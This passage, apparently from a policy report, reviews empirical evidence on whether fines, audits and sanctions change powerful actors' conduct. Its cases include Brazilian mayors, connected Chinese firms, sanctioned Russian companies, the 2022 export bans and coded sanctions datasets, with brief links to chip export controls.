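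The parents in Gneezy and Rustichini's study were not influential, since they had no say over their day-care centre's rules and no official to call on for help. The fine was not a formal sanction either, because a private business imposed it. The teachers always knew who was late, and the fine was less than a babysitter charged for an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

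The first explanation could still matter for a powerful company. A company that fears for its licence but receives a small fine may conclude that its licence was never in danger and offend more, but only if it had overestimated the risk. Norvane's chief executive, who meets the trade minister every month, probably already knows how far officials would go. A first token fine should therefore increase offending more among newcomers than among well-connected companies. The Haifa study cannot test this, because none of the parents had connections.

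### Audits of Brazilian mayors

Mayors have power, and corrupt ones hide what they do. Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited the federal money they receive. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend a week or two checking accounts and visiting building sites. The comptroller publishes their reports and passes them to the police and prosecutors.

Because the audit lottery picked some municipalities more than once, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit in the same round. Those with an earlier audit had 7.9 per cent fewer acts of corruption, such as rigged contracts or missing funds, but a similar amount of simple mismanagement.

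The 7.9 per cent reduction is much smaller than the fall in New York, but the diplomats went from no enforcement to real enforcement, whereas all the Brazilian mayors could expect an audit at some point. The Brazilian figure therefore measures only the effect of having been audited. It may understate that effect, because mayors also learned from their neighbours' audits. Where a municipality had a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced its corruption by 7.5 per cent, so some municipalities in the comparison group had also changed their conduct.

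An audit can make a mayor expect punishment, even though it takes nothing from him directly. To learn which punishments mayors feared, Avis and colleagues estimated a model in which a mayor weighs the money he can take against legal costs and the risk of losing an election. They attribute 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to legal costs and the rest to voters, who may remove corrupt mayors or frighten others into behaving better. But they count as "legal" all costs that do not come from voters, which can include damage to a mayor's reputation, so some of the 72 per cent may not reflect legal punishment.

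Other evidence in the study supports the same conclusion. An audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by about 20 per cent. Mayors in their second term, who could not run for mayor again, reduced corruption by about as much as those who could, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

The penalty these mayors faced went well beyond a fine, because a mayor convicted of misconduct cannot run for any public office for at least five years. This ban is L, the loss of standing, in the extended formula. Convictions rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009. The study therefore supports the idea that officeholders respond when their office is at risk, but it provides little evidence about those who are sure of keeping it.

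Severe legal penalties did not affect everyone in the same way. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats after the same audits. Corrupt bureaucrats also risked severe sanctions, but Ferrali and Kim found short-run improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

Another doubt is that mayors might have learned to hide corruption instead of giving it up. Avis and colleagues checked for this and found that audited mayors did not switch to other kinds of corruption or move spending into sectors where corruption is harder to find. This makes concealment less likely but, as they acknowledge, does not rule it out.

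### Connected executives and workplace deaths in China

Brazil's auditors were largely independent of the mayors they investigated, but China's workplace safety officials may have to inspect a company run by someone who used to outrank them. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied listed Chinese companies in mining, metals, chemicals, construction and similar industries between 2008 and 2013. It counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank.

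Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. In Fisman and Wang's preferred estimates, which allow for other differences between the companies, the death rate at connected companies was two to three times as high.

Ignoring the safety rules could save a company money. The maximum fine was 300,000 renminbi, less than $50,000, although officials could also suspend licences and close mines. Construction companies had to set aside 2 per cent of their costs for safety. Connected companies were more profitable than others and paid fines for pollution less often. In years without a fatal accident, they also had fewer reported safety violations. Fisman and Wang collected these reports from newspapers, so a lack of reports could mean that inspectors stayed away or that the press did not hear about a visit.

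Connected companies could have higher death rates even if their connections did nothing to weaken enforcement, because a company with dangerous mines has more to gain from hiring a former mayor. Fisman and Wang therefore compared each company's death rate in years with and without a connected executive, and found that it was higher in the years with one. This comparison rules out permanent differences between companies as the explanation, but a company might still hire a former official just as it moves into riskier work.

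The comparison combines arrivals with departures, so we cannot tell from it how far deaths fell when a connected executive left. Departures alone would also be hard to interpret, because they often followed an accident. In the year after a fatal accident, companies were less likely to employ a connected executive, and the extra profits of connected companies disappeared. In the 30 trading days after the accident, connected companies' shares fell by as much as 9 per cent relative to those of unconnected companies. A company that then became safer might have done so because it had lost its protection or because the deaths had frightened its managers.

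Fisman and Wang read this pattern as evidence that connections protect a company from inspection but not from the consequences of a fatal accident. In years with deaths, connected and unconnected companies had the same rate of reported violations.

Some provinces changed officials' incentives instead of companies'. Starting in 2005, they made promotion depend on meeting safety targets, and 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had done so by mid-2014. Death rates fell after these laws, mainly at connected companies. In the extended formula, this suggests that p and s depend partly on what an inspector personally stands to lose by looking away. But provinces chose whether and when to adopt the laws, and those that relied more on coal mining were more likely to adopt them. Officials whose promotion depends on the number of deaths also have a reason to underreport them.

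These companies resemble Norvane more closely than the diplomats or the parents do, because large sums were at stake and officials had reasons to be lenient. But unsafe working conditions eventually kill people, and a death is hard to conceal, whereas a prohibited sale may never be discovered. The company's connections could then protect it indefinitely.

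## Studies of Russian firms that were sanctioned and then supported by the state

When a foreign government sanctions a company, the company's own government may compensate it. Economists have studied this most closely in Russia, where the United States and the European Union began sanctioning selected companies and business owners in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

The US used two kinds of sanction. Blocking sanctions forbid almost any transaction with the target and freeze its assets in the US. The narrower sectoral sanctions stop investors from buying the target's new shares or lending to it for more than a short period. Most companies under sectoral sanctions also lost access to some American technology. Both kinds extend to firms in which a target owns at least half the shares.

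Researchers disagree about whether these sanctions harmed the firms. Their studies measure revenue, assets, staff, borrowing and imports, but none measures whether a sanctioned firm or its owners changed their conduct.

### Losses at most targets, but not at strategic firms

Ahn and Ludema's model predicts that a government will absorb the losses of firms it needs. They matched the sanctions lists to nearly 600 firms and more than 2,000 subsidiaries worldwide, using data from 2014 to 2016. In the December 2017 version of their paper, the average targeted firm lost about a quarter of its operating revenue, more than half of its asset value and about a third of its employees, relative to similar firms that were not sanctioned. The 2019 version also reports significant losses on all three measures, with larger losses in sectors that depended on Western services.

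The price of oil, Russia's main export, collapsed in the same period. Ahn and Ludema controlled for shocks to a particular sector in a particular country at a particular time, to keep the collapse from distorting their result.

They also found that firms the Russian government called strategic largely escaped the losses. The government had listed these firms before the sanctions, which is necessary for a fair test of the shielding model. The result supports the model, although the government might have spent more on these firms in those years even without sanctions.

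Firms in which a sanctioned company held only a minority stake lost about as much as firms it controlled, although foreigners could still legally trade with them. One possible reason is "de-risking", in which banks and suppliers drop lawful customers because checking them is expensive and a mistake could be costly. Ahn and Ludema describe a similar finding by Stone. Among Russia's 11 largest energy firms and banks, share prices fell in the targeted sectors, but sanctioned firms did no worse than unsanctioned firms in the same sector. If de-risking also harmed the unsanctioned firms used for comparison, the difference between the two groups understates the full damage.

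### Growth after the sanctions

Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, found the opposite in the accounts of more than 600,000 Russian firms for 2012–2020. Sanctioned firms gained 38 per cent more capital (the book value of assets such as buildings and machinery) than other firms. Other passages and versions of her work give figures between 31 and 35 per cent, including 35 per cent in 2022.

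Her method has four steps:

1. She took the names on the US Treasury's lists and used ownership records to add the firms that these people and companies controlled. This gave her 2,857 sanctioned firms. About half had usable accounts, and just over 900 enter the main estimates.
2. For each firm, she compared the years before the sanction with the years after it. This removes fixed differences between firms, such as the greater size and age of the sanctioned ones.
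3. She subtracted the change over the same years at other firms in the same narrowly defined industry, which removes shocks common to an industry, such as the fall in the oil price. She also allowed firms of different sizes to follow different trends.
4. She checked whether sanctioned firms were already pulling away from the others before 2014, and found no clear sign of it.

In symbols, for firm i in industry j, size group s and year t, she estimated

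ln(K) = φᵢ + γⱼₜ + θₛₜ + β × Sanctioned + error

where K is the firm's capital, φ stands for everything fixed about the firm, γ for whatever happened to its industry that year and θ for the trend among firms of its size. The number of interest is β, the average gap that opens between sanctioned firms and the rest once sanctions begin. It combines the effect of the sanction with the effect of the government's response.

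Relative to unsanctioned firms, sanctioned firms' revenue also grew by about 21 per cent, their spending on materials by more than a fifth, and their wage bills and profits by about 12 per cent each. These figures are sums of money, so the higher spending could mean only that sanctions had made inputs more expensive. Nigmatulina accepts that she cannot separate prices from quantities, but argues that higher costs alone would not explain why profits also grew.

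Blocked firms gained about as much as firms under the narrower sectoral sanctions. Revenue grew more at sanctioned exporters than at other sanctioned firms, which suggests that the exporters found other foreign customers.

The US imposed the sanctions in waves, so Nigmatulina could also compare firms sanctioned early with firms sanctioned later. This comparison is a useful check because both groups were close to the state. Capital again rose after the sanction, but revenue had already been rising before it, either because firms anticipated the sanctions or because the two groups' revenues were following different trends anyway.

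### Contracts, subsidies and credit

Nigmatulina explains the growth as the result of shielding. When a sanction cuts off a foreign loan or customer, the firm turns to its own government and to state-owned banks. They provide a contract, a subsidy or credit, and if this support exceeds the loss, the firm can buy more equipment than before. She tested the explanation by looking for each kind of support in the accounts and in procurement records:

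| Kind of support | Change at sanctioned firms, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Chance of receiving a subsidy | Up 1 percentage point |
| Size of subsidies, among recipients | Roughly tripled |
| Chance of becoming a state supplier | Up 5 percentage points |
| Value of contracts, among suppliers | Up by more than a third |
| Short-term loans | Up about 10 per cent |
| Long-term loans | Up about 14 per cent, but not statistically distinguishable from no change |

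The tripling of subsidies is the weakest of these results because it comes from only 12 sanctioned firms. The figure for contract values is much more reliable, as it is based on 591.

Individual cases fit the pattern. The US sanctioned the businessman Arkady Rotenberg in 2014, and in 2015 his company Stroygazmontazh won a 223.1 billion rouble contract to build a bridge to Crimea. The Russian government gave the sanctioned Bank Rossiya the sole contract to service the domestic wholesale electricity market. It also nationalised another bank, Promsvyazbank, and turned it into a lender to defence companies that had lost money because of sanctions.

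Promsvyazbank's new role is a clear case of shielding. The contract Rotenberg's company won to build the Crimea bridge is harder to classify, because Russia wanted the bridge whether or not he was under sanctions, and his company might have won the work anyway.

The averages raise the same doubt, because some of what looks like compensation for sanctions may be spending on rearmament. After the sanctions, revenue at sanctioned firms that supplied the defence sector rose by more than 40 per cent relative to unsanctioned firms. Nigmatulina observes that Russia was preparing for war, as became clear in 2022. She compares firms within the same industry, which removes the effect of any increase in military spending that benefited a whole industry, but not the effect of orders that officials steered to particular firms.

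Rearmament is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because sanctioned firms that were on none of the government's strategic lists still gained about 15 per cent in revenue and 29 per cent in capital. Firms in which a sanctioned owner held only a minority stake were not legally under sanctions, but they also gained, though less than the others. Having a favoured owner may therefore have brought some support regardless of the sanction.

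### Why the two studies disagree

Nigmatulina gives two reasons for the conflict with Ahn and Ludema's results. The main one is that their sample combines firms in Russia with firms abroad that belonged to sanctioned Russians. Foreign authorities can freeze the assets of companies on their territory, and the Russian state has fewer ways to help those companies. Some of them had to stop operating and eventually closed, which could sharply lower the sample's average even if firms in Russia were growing.

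Her other reason is that Ahn and Ludema's data end in 2016, after roughly one full year of sanctions, when much of the state's help may not yet have arrived. Gaur and co-authors found that losses at sanctioned Russian firms faded within about two years, which fits this explanation.

Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, criticises Ahn and Ludema's use of unsanctioned peers for comparison because these include foreign companies that faced different economic conditions. This objection is weaker against the 2017 version of their study, in which they allowed for shocks to each sector in each country and so in effect compared Russian firms mainly with other Russian firms. This adjustment does not answer Nigmatulina's point about location, because a sanctioned company abroad still counts towards the average loss.

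If location is the explanation, the losses Ahn and Ludema found should disappear when companies outside Russia are removed from their sample. If timing is the explanation, firms inside Russia should show losses in 2015 and 2016 and then recover.

Both results could also be correct for different purposes. Nigmatulina's sample is better for judging whether a government can protect companies on its own territory, and it covers more years. Ahn and Ludema's sample provides more information about the international holdings of sanctioned owners, which a home government cannot easily protect.

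Both studies found that strategic firms did better than other sanctioned firms, and Nigmatulina estimates that their revenue gain was about 26 percentage points larger. The studies disagree about the other sanctioned firms. Under the shielding model, firms the government does not need should bear their own losses, but in Nigmatulina's data these firms grew too. Either the government valued many more firms than its lists suggest, or something other than deliberate protection helped these firms.

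### Banks that preferred large borrowers

Keerati offers an explanation that does not depend on deliberate protection. His study of the US financial sanctions compares firms operating within Russia. As intended, the sanctions stopped new foreign borrowing by the targets, with very few exceptions. Yet the targets' assets shrank by 29 per cent less than those of unsanctioned firms.

In his account, the sanctioned firms had previously borrowed cheaply abroad, while most other firms borrowed at home. Once the sanctioned firms lost their foreign lenders, they competed for domestic loans and pushed up interest rates. Higher rates alone would have hurt them most, because they had been paying the least. But Russian banks also became more cautious and saw the sanctioned firms as safer borrowers because of their size and importance to the economy. Smaller firms found it harder to borrow at any interest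 rate.

This affects how to read a relative gain. Suppose that sanctioned firms shrink from 100 to 90 while other firms shrink from 100 to 70. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(90 − 100) − (70 − 100) = +20

although every firm is worse off. It shows that the sanctioned firms gained ground on the others, but it does not show that sanctions left them better off than they would otherwise have been. If the targets took loans that other firms would have received, the sanctions changed the comparison group too. Nigmatulina's 38 per cent is also a relative figure, so the same caution applies to it.

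Keerati considered government support as an alternative explanation and concluded that it was only a partial one. He relies partly on annual reports in which major sanctioned banks describe giving priority to larger and more resilient borrowers. Nigmatulina replies that the state dominates Russian banking, so the banks probably helped sanctioned firms directly rather than because of market incentives.

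The two explanations are difficult to separate when the state owns the lender. A state bank that lends to a large oil company may be following orders, or it may consider the loan commercially safe because it expects the government to rescue the company if it gets into trouble. Comparing how private and state-owned banks lend to the same firms would help. If private banks favoured sanctioned firms just as strongly, that would support Keerati's account. Nigmatulina's evidence on government contracts is harder to explain through banking, because banks' judgements of credit risk do not decide which firms win those contracts.

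### What the support cost Russia

Shielding can cost a country more than the money its government spends, because the economy produces less from the same resources if support goes to firms that use capital badly. Nigmatulina's slides illustrate this with invented figures for two oil companies. One more unit of capital produces $5 of value at state-owned Rosneft and $10 at privately owned Lukoil, so moving a unit from Lukoil to Rosneft costs the industry $5.

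Before 2014, the firms that were later sanctioned already had more capital than their output justified, even compared with other large firms. Sanctions that deprived them of capital might therefore have made the Russian economy more efficient. Instead, their capital grew faster than their revenue, and their revenue per rouble of capital fell by about 10 per cent relative to other firms. State-owned companies account for most of that fall.

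Nigmatulina used these estimates in several models of the whole economy to calculate the effect on total factor productivity, which is how much a country produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Her headline figure is a loss of 0.33 per cent over the period, from a shortcut formula that assumes a particular statistical distribution of productivity and distortions across firms. The full version of the same model, which does not need that assumption, gives a loss of 0.10 per cent, as does a model that includes trade between industries. A calculation based on the growth in sanctioned firms' capital gives 1.02 per cent. The evidence therefore supports a loss of between about 0.1 and 1 per cent, if the gains at sanctioned firms really came from the sanctions and the response to them.

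These figures leave out the direct expense to the government. In 2015 Russia began a programme worth about 1.4 trillion roubles to recapitalise banks affected by the sanctions. The figures also leave out any fall in the country's total supply of capital and labour, which Nigmatulina thinks is likely. In Keerati's model, where the effect comes through credit instead of state protection, Russian households lose about 1 per cent of their welfare.

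Ahn and Ludema estimate the cost of shielding from how much better strategic firms performed than other sanctioned firms, so their estimate would be too high if strategic firms were growing for other reasons, such as military orders.

The two approaches also differ on who pays for shielding firms. In Ahn and Ludema's model, the government pays, which is supposed to put pressure on it. Nigmatulina argues that the government passed the cost on to taxpayers and to firms without connections. If she is right, shielding put less pressure on Russia's leaders than its total cost suggests, because much of that cost fell on people with little influence over them.

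### Connected firms in Iran

In Iran, researchers studied the opposite case, in which investors expected sanctions to end. According to Ahn and Ludema, a study by Draca and colleagues tracked share prices on the Tehran Stock Exchange during the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Firms linked to sanctioned organisations earned significant positive returns when the negotiators made a breakthrough.

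If the Iranian government had fully compensated these firms, the prospect of sanctions relief should have added little to their value. The result suggests that investors thought sanctions were still costing the firms money. Whether these firms had suffered more than others under sanctions is less clear, since well-connected companies may also have been best placed to win business from returning foreign investors.

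Iranian exporters also found ways around restrictions. Ahn and Ludema cite research by Haidar, who used customs records to study non-oil exports after export sanctions in 2008. He found significant "export deflection", meaning that exporters sent goods to other destinations once the original ones closed. His data end in 2011, before the main oil and financial sanctions of 2012.

### The export bans of 2022

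After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments went beyond naming firms and banned exports of whole categories of goods to Russia. These goods had made up 36 per cent of Russia's imports by value before the war. Egorov, Korovkin, Nigmatulina and a colleague (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, traced the bans' effects using Russian customs records, the accounts of more than 2 million firms, railway shipments and government contracts.

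Egorov and colleagues compared imports by product and country of origin, such as one type of machine tool from Germany. Because the banning countries did not all ban the same products, the researchers could compare imports of a banned product with imports of the same product from a country that had not banned it. They left out imports of banned products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, because the bans increased those imports and including them would have exaggerated the difference.

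In the November 2025 version, direct imports of banned goods fell by 55 per cent relative to other imports, compared with 62 per cent in the August 2025 version. The decline grew over time, reaching nearly 72 per cent by the end of 2023 in the November version.

Meanwhile, imports of the banned products from friendly countries rose by nearly 150 per cent. Russian customs forms record where a shipment came from and where the goods were made, so Egorov and colleagues could distinguish rerouted goods from substitutes. Almost all of the increase was rerouting, and about two-thirds of it consisted of goods made in countries that had banned their export, probably in breach of the rules. Across all routes, imports of the banned products fell by 27 per cent, so rerouting replaced about half of what the bans had cut off.

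The remaining shortage reduced production. Russian firms that had imported the banned goods before the war lost 14 per cent of their revenue relative to other firms, and had not recovered by the end of 2023. The loss was about 20 per cent in science and technology. Competitors did not make up for the loss, and firms that bought from or sold to the affected firms also suffered.

The state did not offset these losses with government contracts. The annual value of the contracts won by the affected firms fell by 31 per cent, whereas the value of contracts at sanctioned firms had risen after 2014. Officials may have chosen not to help, or firms without parts may have been unable to fulfil the orders.

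### Why missing inputs are harder to replace than money

A government can replace money more easily than specialised goods. A state bank can match a foreign loan that Norvane has lost, but to replace its lost foreign chips, someone has to make new ones and be willing to sell them. State support for chips helps only as far as it pays for smuggling, inferior substitutes or a domestic industry that may take years to build.

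The contrast between the Russian episodes fits this explanation, but the episodes also differ in other ways. The 2014 measures were not purely financial, since blocking sanctions also prohibited sales of goods to their targets, and those firms grew too. The 2022 restrictions also differed in whom they covered. If a ban applies to one named firm, other firms can still import the same machine and pass it on, whereas a ban on the machine itself affects every buyer in the country.

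The number of firms also matters, because a government can favour several hundred companies at everyone else's expense but has much less room to do so when a third of the country's imports are under a ban. Most firms in the 2022 study were also ordinary importers, not companies that foreign governments had singled out for their closeness to the Kremlin. The average loss could therefore hide generous support for a few favourites, although revenue also fell among firms that had ever taken part in military procurement.

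The bans appear to have failed for the goods Russia needed most. The August version of *Trade Sanctions* reports that imports of critical components used directly in weapons did not fall, and that supplies of them from friendly countries rose. Buyers with the most urgent needs probably tried hardest to meet them. Average imports can therefore fall sharply even if a sanction does little to reduce the capacity it targets.

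US compute controls use both designs. The Entity List names organisations, as the 2014 measures did, and the licence requirements for advanced chips apply to whole countries, as the 2022 bans did.

### What conduct would have had to change

The US Treasury secretary at the time said that the 2014 sanctions should create "clear incentives to end malign behavior". It is hard to say what that would have meant for many of the firms, because the US chose its targets largely by owner or industry. Most of the firms in Nigmatulina's sample were sanctioned only because a listed person or company owned them. A subsidiary that makes building materials, for example, has no malign behavior of its own to end. An arms maker could refuse military orders, and an owner could sell his shares or press the government to change its policy, but none of these choices appears in the data.

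These studies show only how suppliers behaved. The fall in direct imports after 2022 shows that many Western exporters obeyed the bans, and the rerouted shipments suggest that other traders did not.

The studies also do not measure the sanctions' effect on the Russian government. Ahn and Ludema noted in 2017 that the sanctions had clearly not restored Ukraine's territorial integrity, but this does not show what Russia would have done without them. Egorov and colleagues examined Russia's productive capacity instead, because political concessions often take time.

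Nigmatulina concludes in her slides that elites became "empowered, rather than 'split'". Her figures show that their firms grew relative to others, but not how the owners used their influence. Shielding might even have made owners less willing to oppose the government, because a firm that depends more on state contracts has more to lose. Testing this would require comparing what sanctioned owners did before and after they were listed with what similar owners who were not sanctioned did over the same period.

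## Coded records of sanctions against states and members of their elites

The studies of Russian firms measured what sanctions cost their targets and sometimes what those targets could still produce. Political scientists have tried to measure conduct directly by collecting as many past episodes of sanctions as they can find, reading the history of each, and coding whether the target did what the sanctioning government wanted. Most targets in these records are states, so the person who decides whether to comply is usually a ruler who intends to stay in office.

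### How researchers score an episode

The best-known record comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, whose third edition covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several targets or aims, which brings the total to 204 observations. Each observation receives two marks from 1 to 4. The first records how far the sanctioning government got the result it wanted. The second records how much the sanctions contributed, as opposed to military action, for example, or the passage of time. The two are then multiplied:

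success score = result × contribution

Each case's score is the rating for the result multiplied by the rating for the contribution of sanctions, and a score of 9 or more counts as a success. The end of apartheid in South Africa gets 4 for the result and 3 for the contribution of sanctions, so it scores 12. The fall of General Raoul Cédras, Haiti's military ruler, also gets 4 for the result, but only 1 for the contribution of sanctions, because they drove desperate migrants towards the United States. Haiti therefore scores 4 and counts as a failure, although Cédras lost power.

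By this measure, 70 of the 204 observations were successes, or 34 per cent. The rate depended on what the sanctioning government wanted:

| Aim | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
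| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |

If only the result counted, the success rate would be 54 per cent. In about a fifth of the observations, the sanctioning government got at least part of what it wanted but the coders gave sanctions little of the credit. How much credit they gave depended on a judgement about what would have happened without the sanctions, which Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. They base it largely on the opinions of scholars who had studied the individual cases.

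Other researchers have objected that a statistical analysis should estimate the contribution of sanctions, so the measure of the outcome should not already include it. Hufbauer and colleagues reply that policymakers want to know both the outcome and how much sanctions contributed to it, and they report statistical results for each score separately.

Autocracies gave way less often than democracies (28 per cent against 47), and adversaries less often than friendly states (19 per cent against 46). When the demand is for democracy, an autocrat may risk his wealth and physical safety by complying. These differences don't show how the same ruler would respond to a different sanction, because governments demand different things of friends and enemies. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed an earlier edition of the data and found that most of the relationships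 behind that edition's policy advice were statistically insignificant. In the third edition's regressions, the economic cost to the target is one of the few consistently significant factors.

### Pape's recount

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back to the second edition, which had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, if the threat or use of sanctions came before the concession, and if no other explanation was more credible. Only five cases passed, or about 4 per cent. He rejected the other 35 for these reasons:

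- In 18 cases force decided the outcome, through military defeat, the threat of it, or a coup or assassination with foreign backing.
- In 8 cases the target made no meaningful concession.
- Another 6 were trade disputes or otherwise did not qualify as economic sanctions.
- The evidence in the remaining 3 was indeterminate.

Some of the corrections are hard to dispute. The second edition counted the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925 as a sanctions success, but according to Pape the League had rejected economic sanctions and sent warships instead. India's army conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948, so sanctions can explain little of that outcome.

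In other cases, researchers disagree about how much credit sanctions deserve for a concession. When the Netherlands cut off aid to Suriname in the 1980s, the military ruler eventually made concessions. Hufbauer and colleagues scored the sanctions' contribution 3 out of 4, while Pape gave the sanctions no credit because he thought a guerrilla threat had forced the concessions. If a concession comes long after sanctions but shortly after a military threat, Pape credits the threat unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise at the time. This rule will miss cases in which years of sanctions had already weakened a target's ability to resist.

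Pape also re-examined only the cases coded as successes. This could lower the success rate but not raise it, because it left uncorrected any successes that the original coders had mistaken for failures.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied that the study tested whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, but Pape had judged it as if it tested whether they caused the outcome. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Both positions are coherent, but they address different questions. A government already preparing to use force may want to know whether sanctions would help, whereas one that hopes to avoid force needs to know whether sanctions could succeed alone. For the second government, Pape's figure is closer to correct, though probably too low.

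In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, Baldwin argues that neither figure can settle whether to impose sanctions, because that also depends on their cost and on the alternatives. A measure that works one time in ten may still be the best one available. Baldwin had earlier made the stronger claim that sanctions partly succeed if they harm a target that defies them. Pape objects that by this definition sanctions could never fail.

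### Which aim is counted

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, coded United Nations sanctions separately for each of three purposes: coercing a target, constraining it and signalling support for a norm. Biersteker and Bergeijk report that sanctions were effective 10 per cent of the time when the aim was to coerce and 27 per cent when the aim was to constrain or signal.

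Combining these figures into one success rate requires a rule for what counts as success. Suppose 100 episodes each had all three aims, and sanctions coerced the target in 10, constrained it in 27 and sent an effective signal in 27. If achieving any one aim counts as success, the overall rate is between 27 and 64 per cent, depending on how far the successes overlap. If sanctions must achieve all three aims, the rate cannot be higher than 10 per cent.

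Published summaries give different overall rates. An early analysis in *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* gave 31 per cent. Thomas Biersteker, one of the consortium's leaders, later put the rate at about 20 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum's *The UN has more sanctions in place than ever* (2016). The 10 per cent figure is the most relevant to whether sanctions change conduct, although a constrained target may also have had to change its strategy.

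Many of the UN's targets had little in common with a large company. Eckert testified to the US Senate that 59 per cent of UN sanctions episodes concerned armed conflict. A rebel commander may be fighting for his life, which makes him hard to coerce, and he may have no foreign bank account to freeze.

Compute controls are closer to constraint than to coercion because they mainly limit what a developer can build. Pape would call them a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary specific critical goods to prevent or delay its military improvement. He excludes such embargoes from his count, so his 4 per cent figure has no bearing on whether chip controls can limit capacity. The nearest category in Hufbauer and colleagues' record is the weakening of military potential, with 9 successes in 29 cases. It includes the Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, but also the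 blockades of the two world wars.

The same episode can count as a success or a failure depending on which aim the coder assigns to the sanctions. The 2014 sanctions on Russia did not make it return Crimea, but Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024), in *The Economics of Sanctions*, think the sanctions probably contributed to Russia's decision not to advance further that year. If the aim was to reverse the annexation, a coder would give the result a 1. If it was to stop the advance, the same coder might give 3 for the result and 3 for the contribution, which would make the episode a success, although nobody can observe whether Russia would have advanced further without the sanctions.

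According to Itskhoki and Ribakova, the risk of further financial sanctions may have restrained Russia in 2014, when it was not prepared for them. But imposing mild sanctions as a warning also gives the target time to prepare for harsher ones, and they think Russia used the following years to do so.

### Threats that never became sanctions

Only 11 of the 204 observations in Hufbauer and colleagues' older data are threats that a government made but never carried out. If targets often give in before a sanction takes effect, as Drezner predicts, most of the successes are missing from the data.

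Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, used newspapers and other records of events to build a dataset of 1,412 cases in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policy. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases and only threatened them in the other 567, or 40 per cent.

A record of imposed sanctions leaves out much of what governments do, but not all of the 567 threats succeeded. The target may have given in, the two sides may have settled, or the threatening government may have dropped the matter. If a threat disappears from the news for a year, Morgan and colleagues treat the case as over, so a forgotten threat and a quietly effective one can look alike.

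Any overall success rate calculated from this dataset also depends on how compromises are counted, because Morgan and colleagues record negotiated settlements separately from concessions. The rate would not be directly comparable with the 34 per cent in the older record, since 48 per cent of the cases in the newer dataset are purely trade disputes, which Pape, like Hufbauer and colleagues, meant to exclude. Demands in trade disputes, such as those over car parts, are usually smaller than a demand that a ruler resign.

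Threats can have a higher success rate than imposed sanctions without being more powerful, because some of the targets most likely to concede do so before sanctions are imposed. Suppose that a government threatens 100 targets. Fifty are flexible and concede with a probability of 60 per cent under either kind of pressure, while the other 50 never concede. Thirty targets concede to the threat, a success rate of 30 per cent. The government then sanctions the remaining 70, of whom only 20 are flexible. Twelve of those concede, so the success rate of sanctions is 17 per cent. The threat looks almost twice as effective, although threats and sanctions had the same effect on any given target.

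Other selection effects make threats look less effective. Governments sometimes bluff, and targets that recognise a bluff ignore it, which lowers the success rate of threats. The sanctions that governments impose, by contrast, disproportionately follow serious threats. A fair test would compare similar targets facing the same demand, some with good reason to believe the threat and some without.

Even this dataset omits a further group of successes. Morgan and colleagues exclude standing threats, such as a law that will penalise any state that tests a nuclear weapon, unless a particular state is already breaking the rule. Otherwise, nearly every state in the world would count as a success. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that the dataset does not record a state that never breaks the rule, even if the law deterred it. Any study of export controls has the same problem, because a company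 that decides against smuggling chips leaves no case to code.

There is some evidence that punishing one actor discourages others. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Petrescu, which found that after sanctions were imposed on a party to a military conflict, both that party and similar countries were modestly less likely to enter new conflicts over the next five years. A sanction could therefore have changed later conduct even if it failed to stop the first conflict.

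### What sanctioned business figures did

Freezing a ruler's money has seldom been enough to remove him. Hufbauer and colleagues report that US asset freezes failed to remove either Cédras or Manuel Noriega, the military ruler of Panama. The US government gradually weakened its wider sanctions on Panama with exemptions because it didn't want to wreck the country's economy, and it eventually sent troops.

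Most business owners, by contrast, cannot change their government's policy. In March 2022 Mikhail Fridman, a founder of Russia's Alfa-Bank, said that he had no influence over Vladimir Putin and that sanctioning him would not stop the war in Ukraine. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, a sanction could change only what he said about politics, what he did with his property and where he lived.

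An owner deciding whether to comply has to weigh penalties from both sides. Suppose he has $2 billion frozen abroad and $8 billion in Russian companies. If condemning the war would release the frozen money but lead Russia to seize his holdings there, he would lose $6 billion by speaking out. An owner with $8 billion abroad and $2 billion in Russia would gain $6 billion. Owners who are better protected at home have more to lose by breaking with the government that protects them.

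Britain sanctioned Oleg Tinkov, the founder of a large Russian bank, in March 2022, and in April he publicly condemned the war in Ukraine. Within days he sold his 35 per cent stake in the bank to a company belonging to another Russian billionaire. He later said that he had received a small fraction of the stake's value and that officials had threatened to nationalise the bank.

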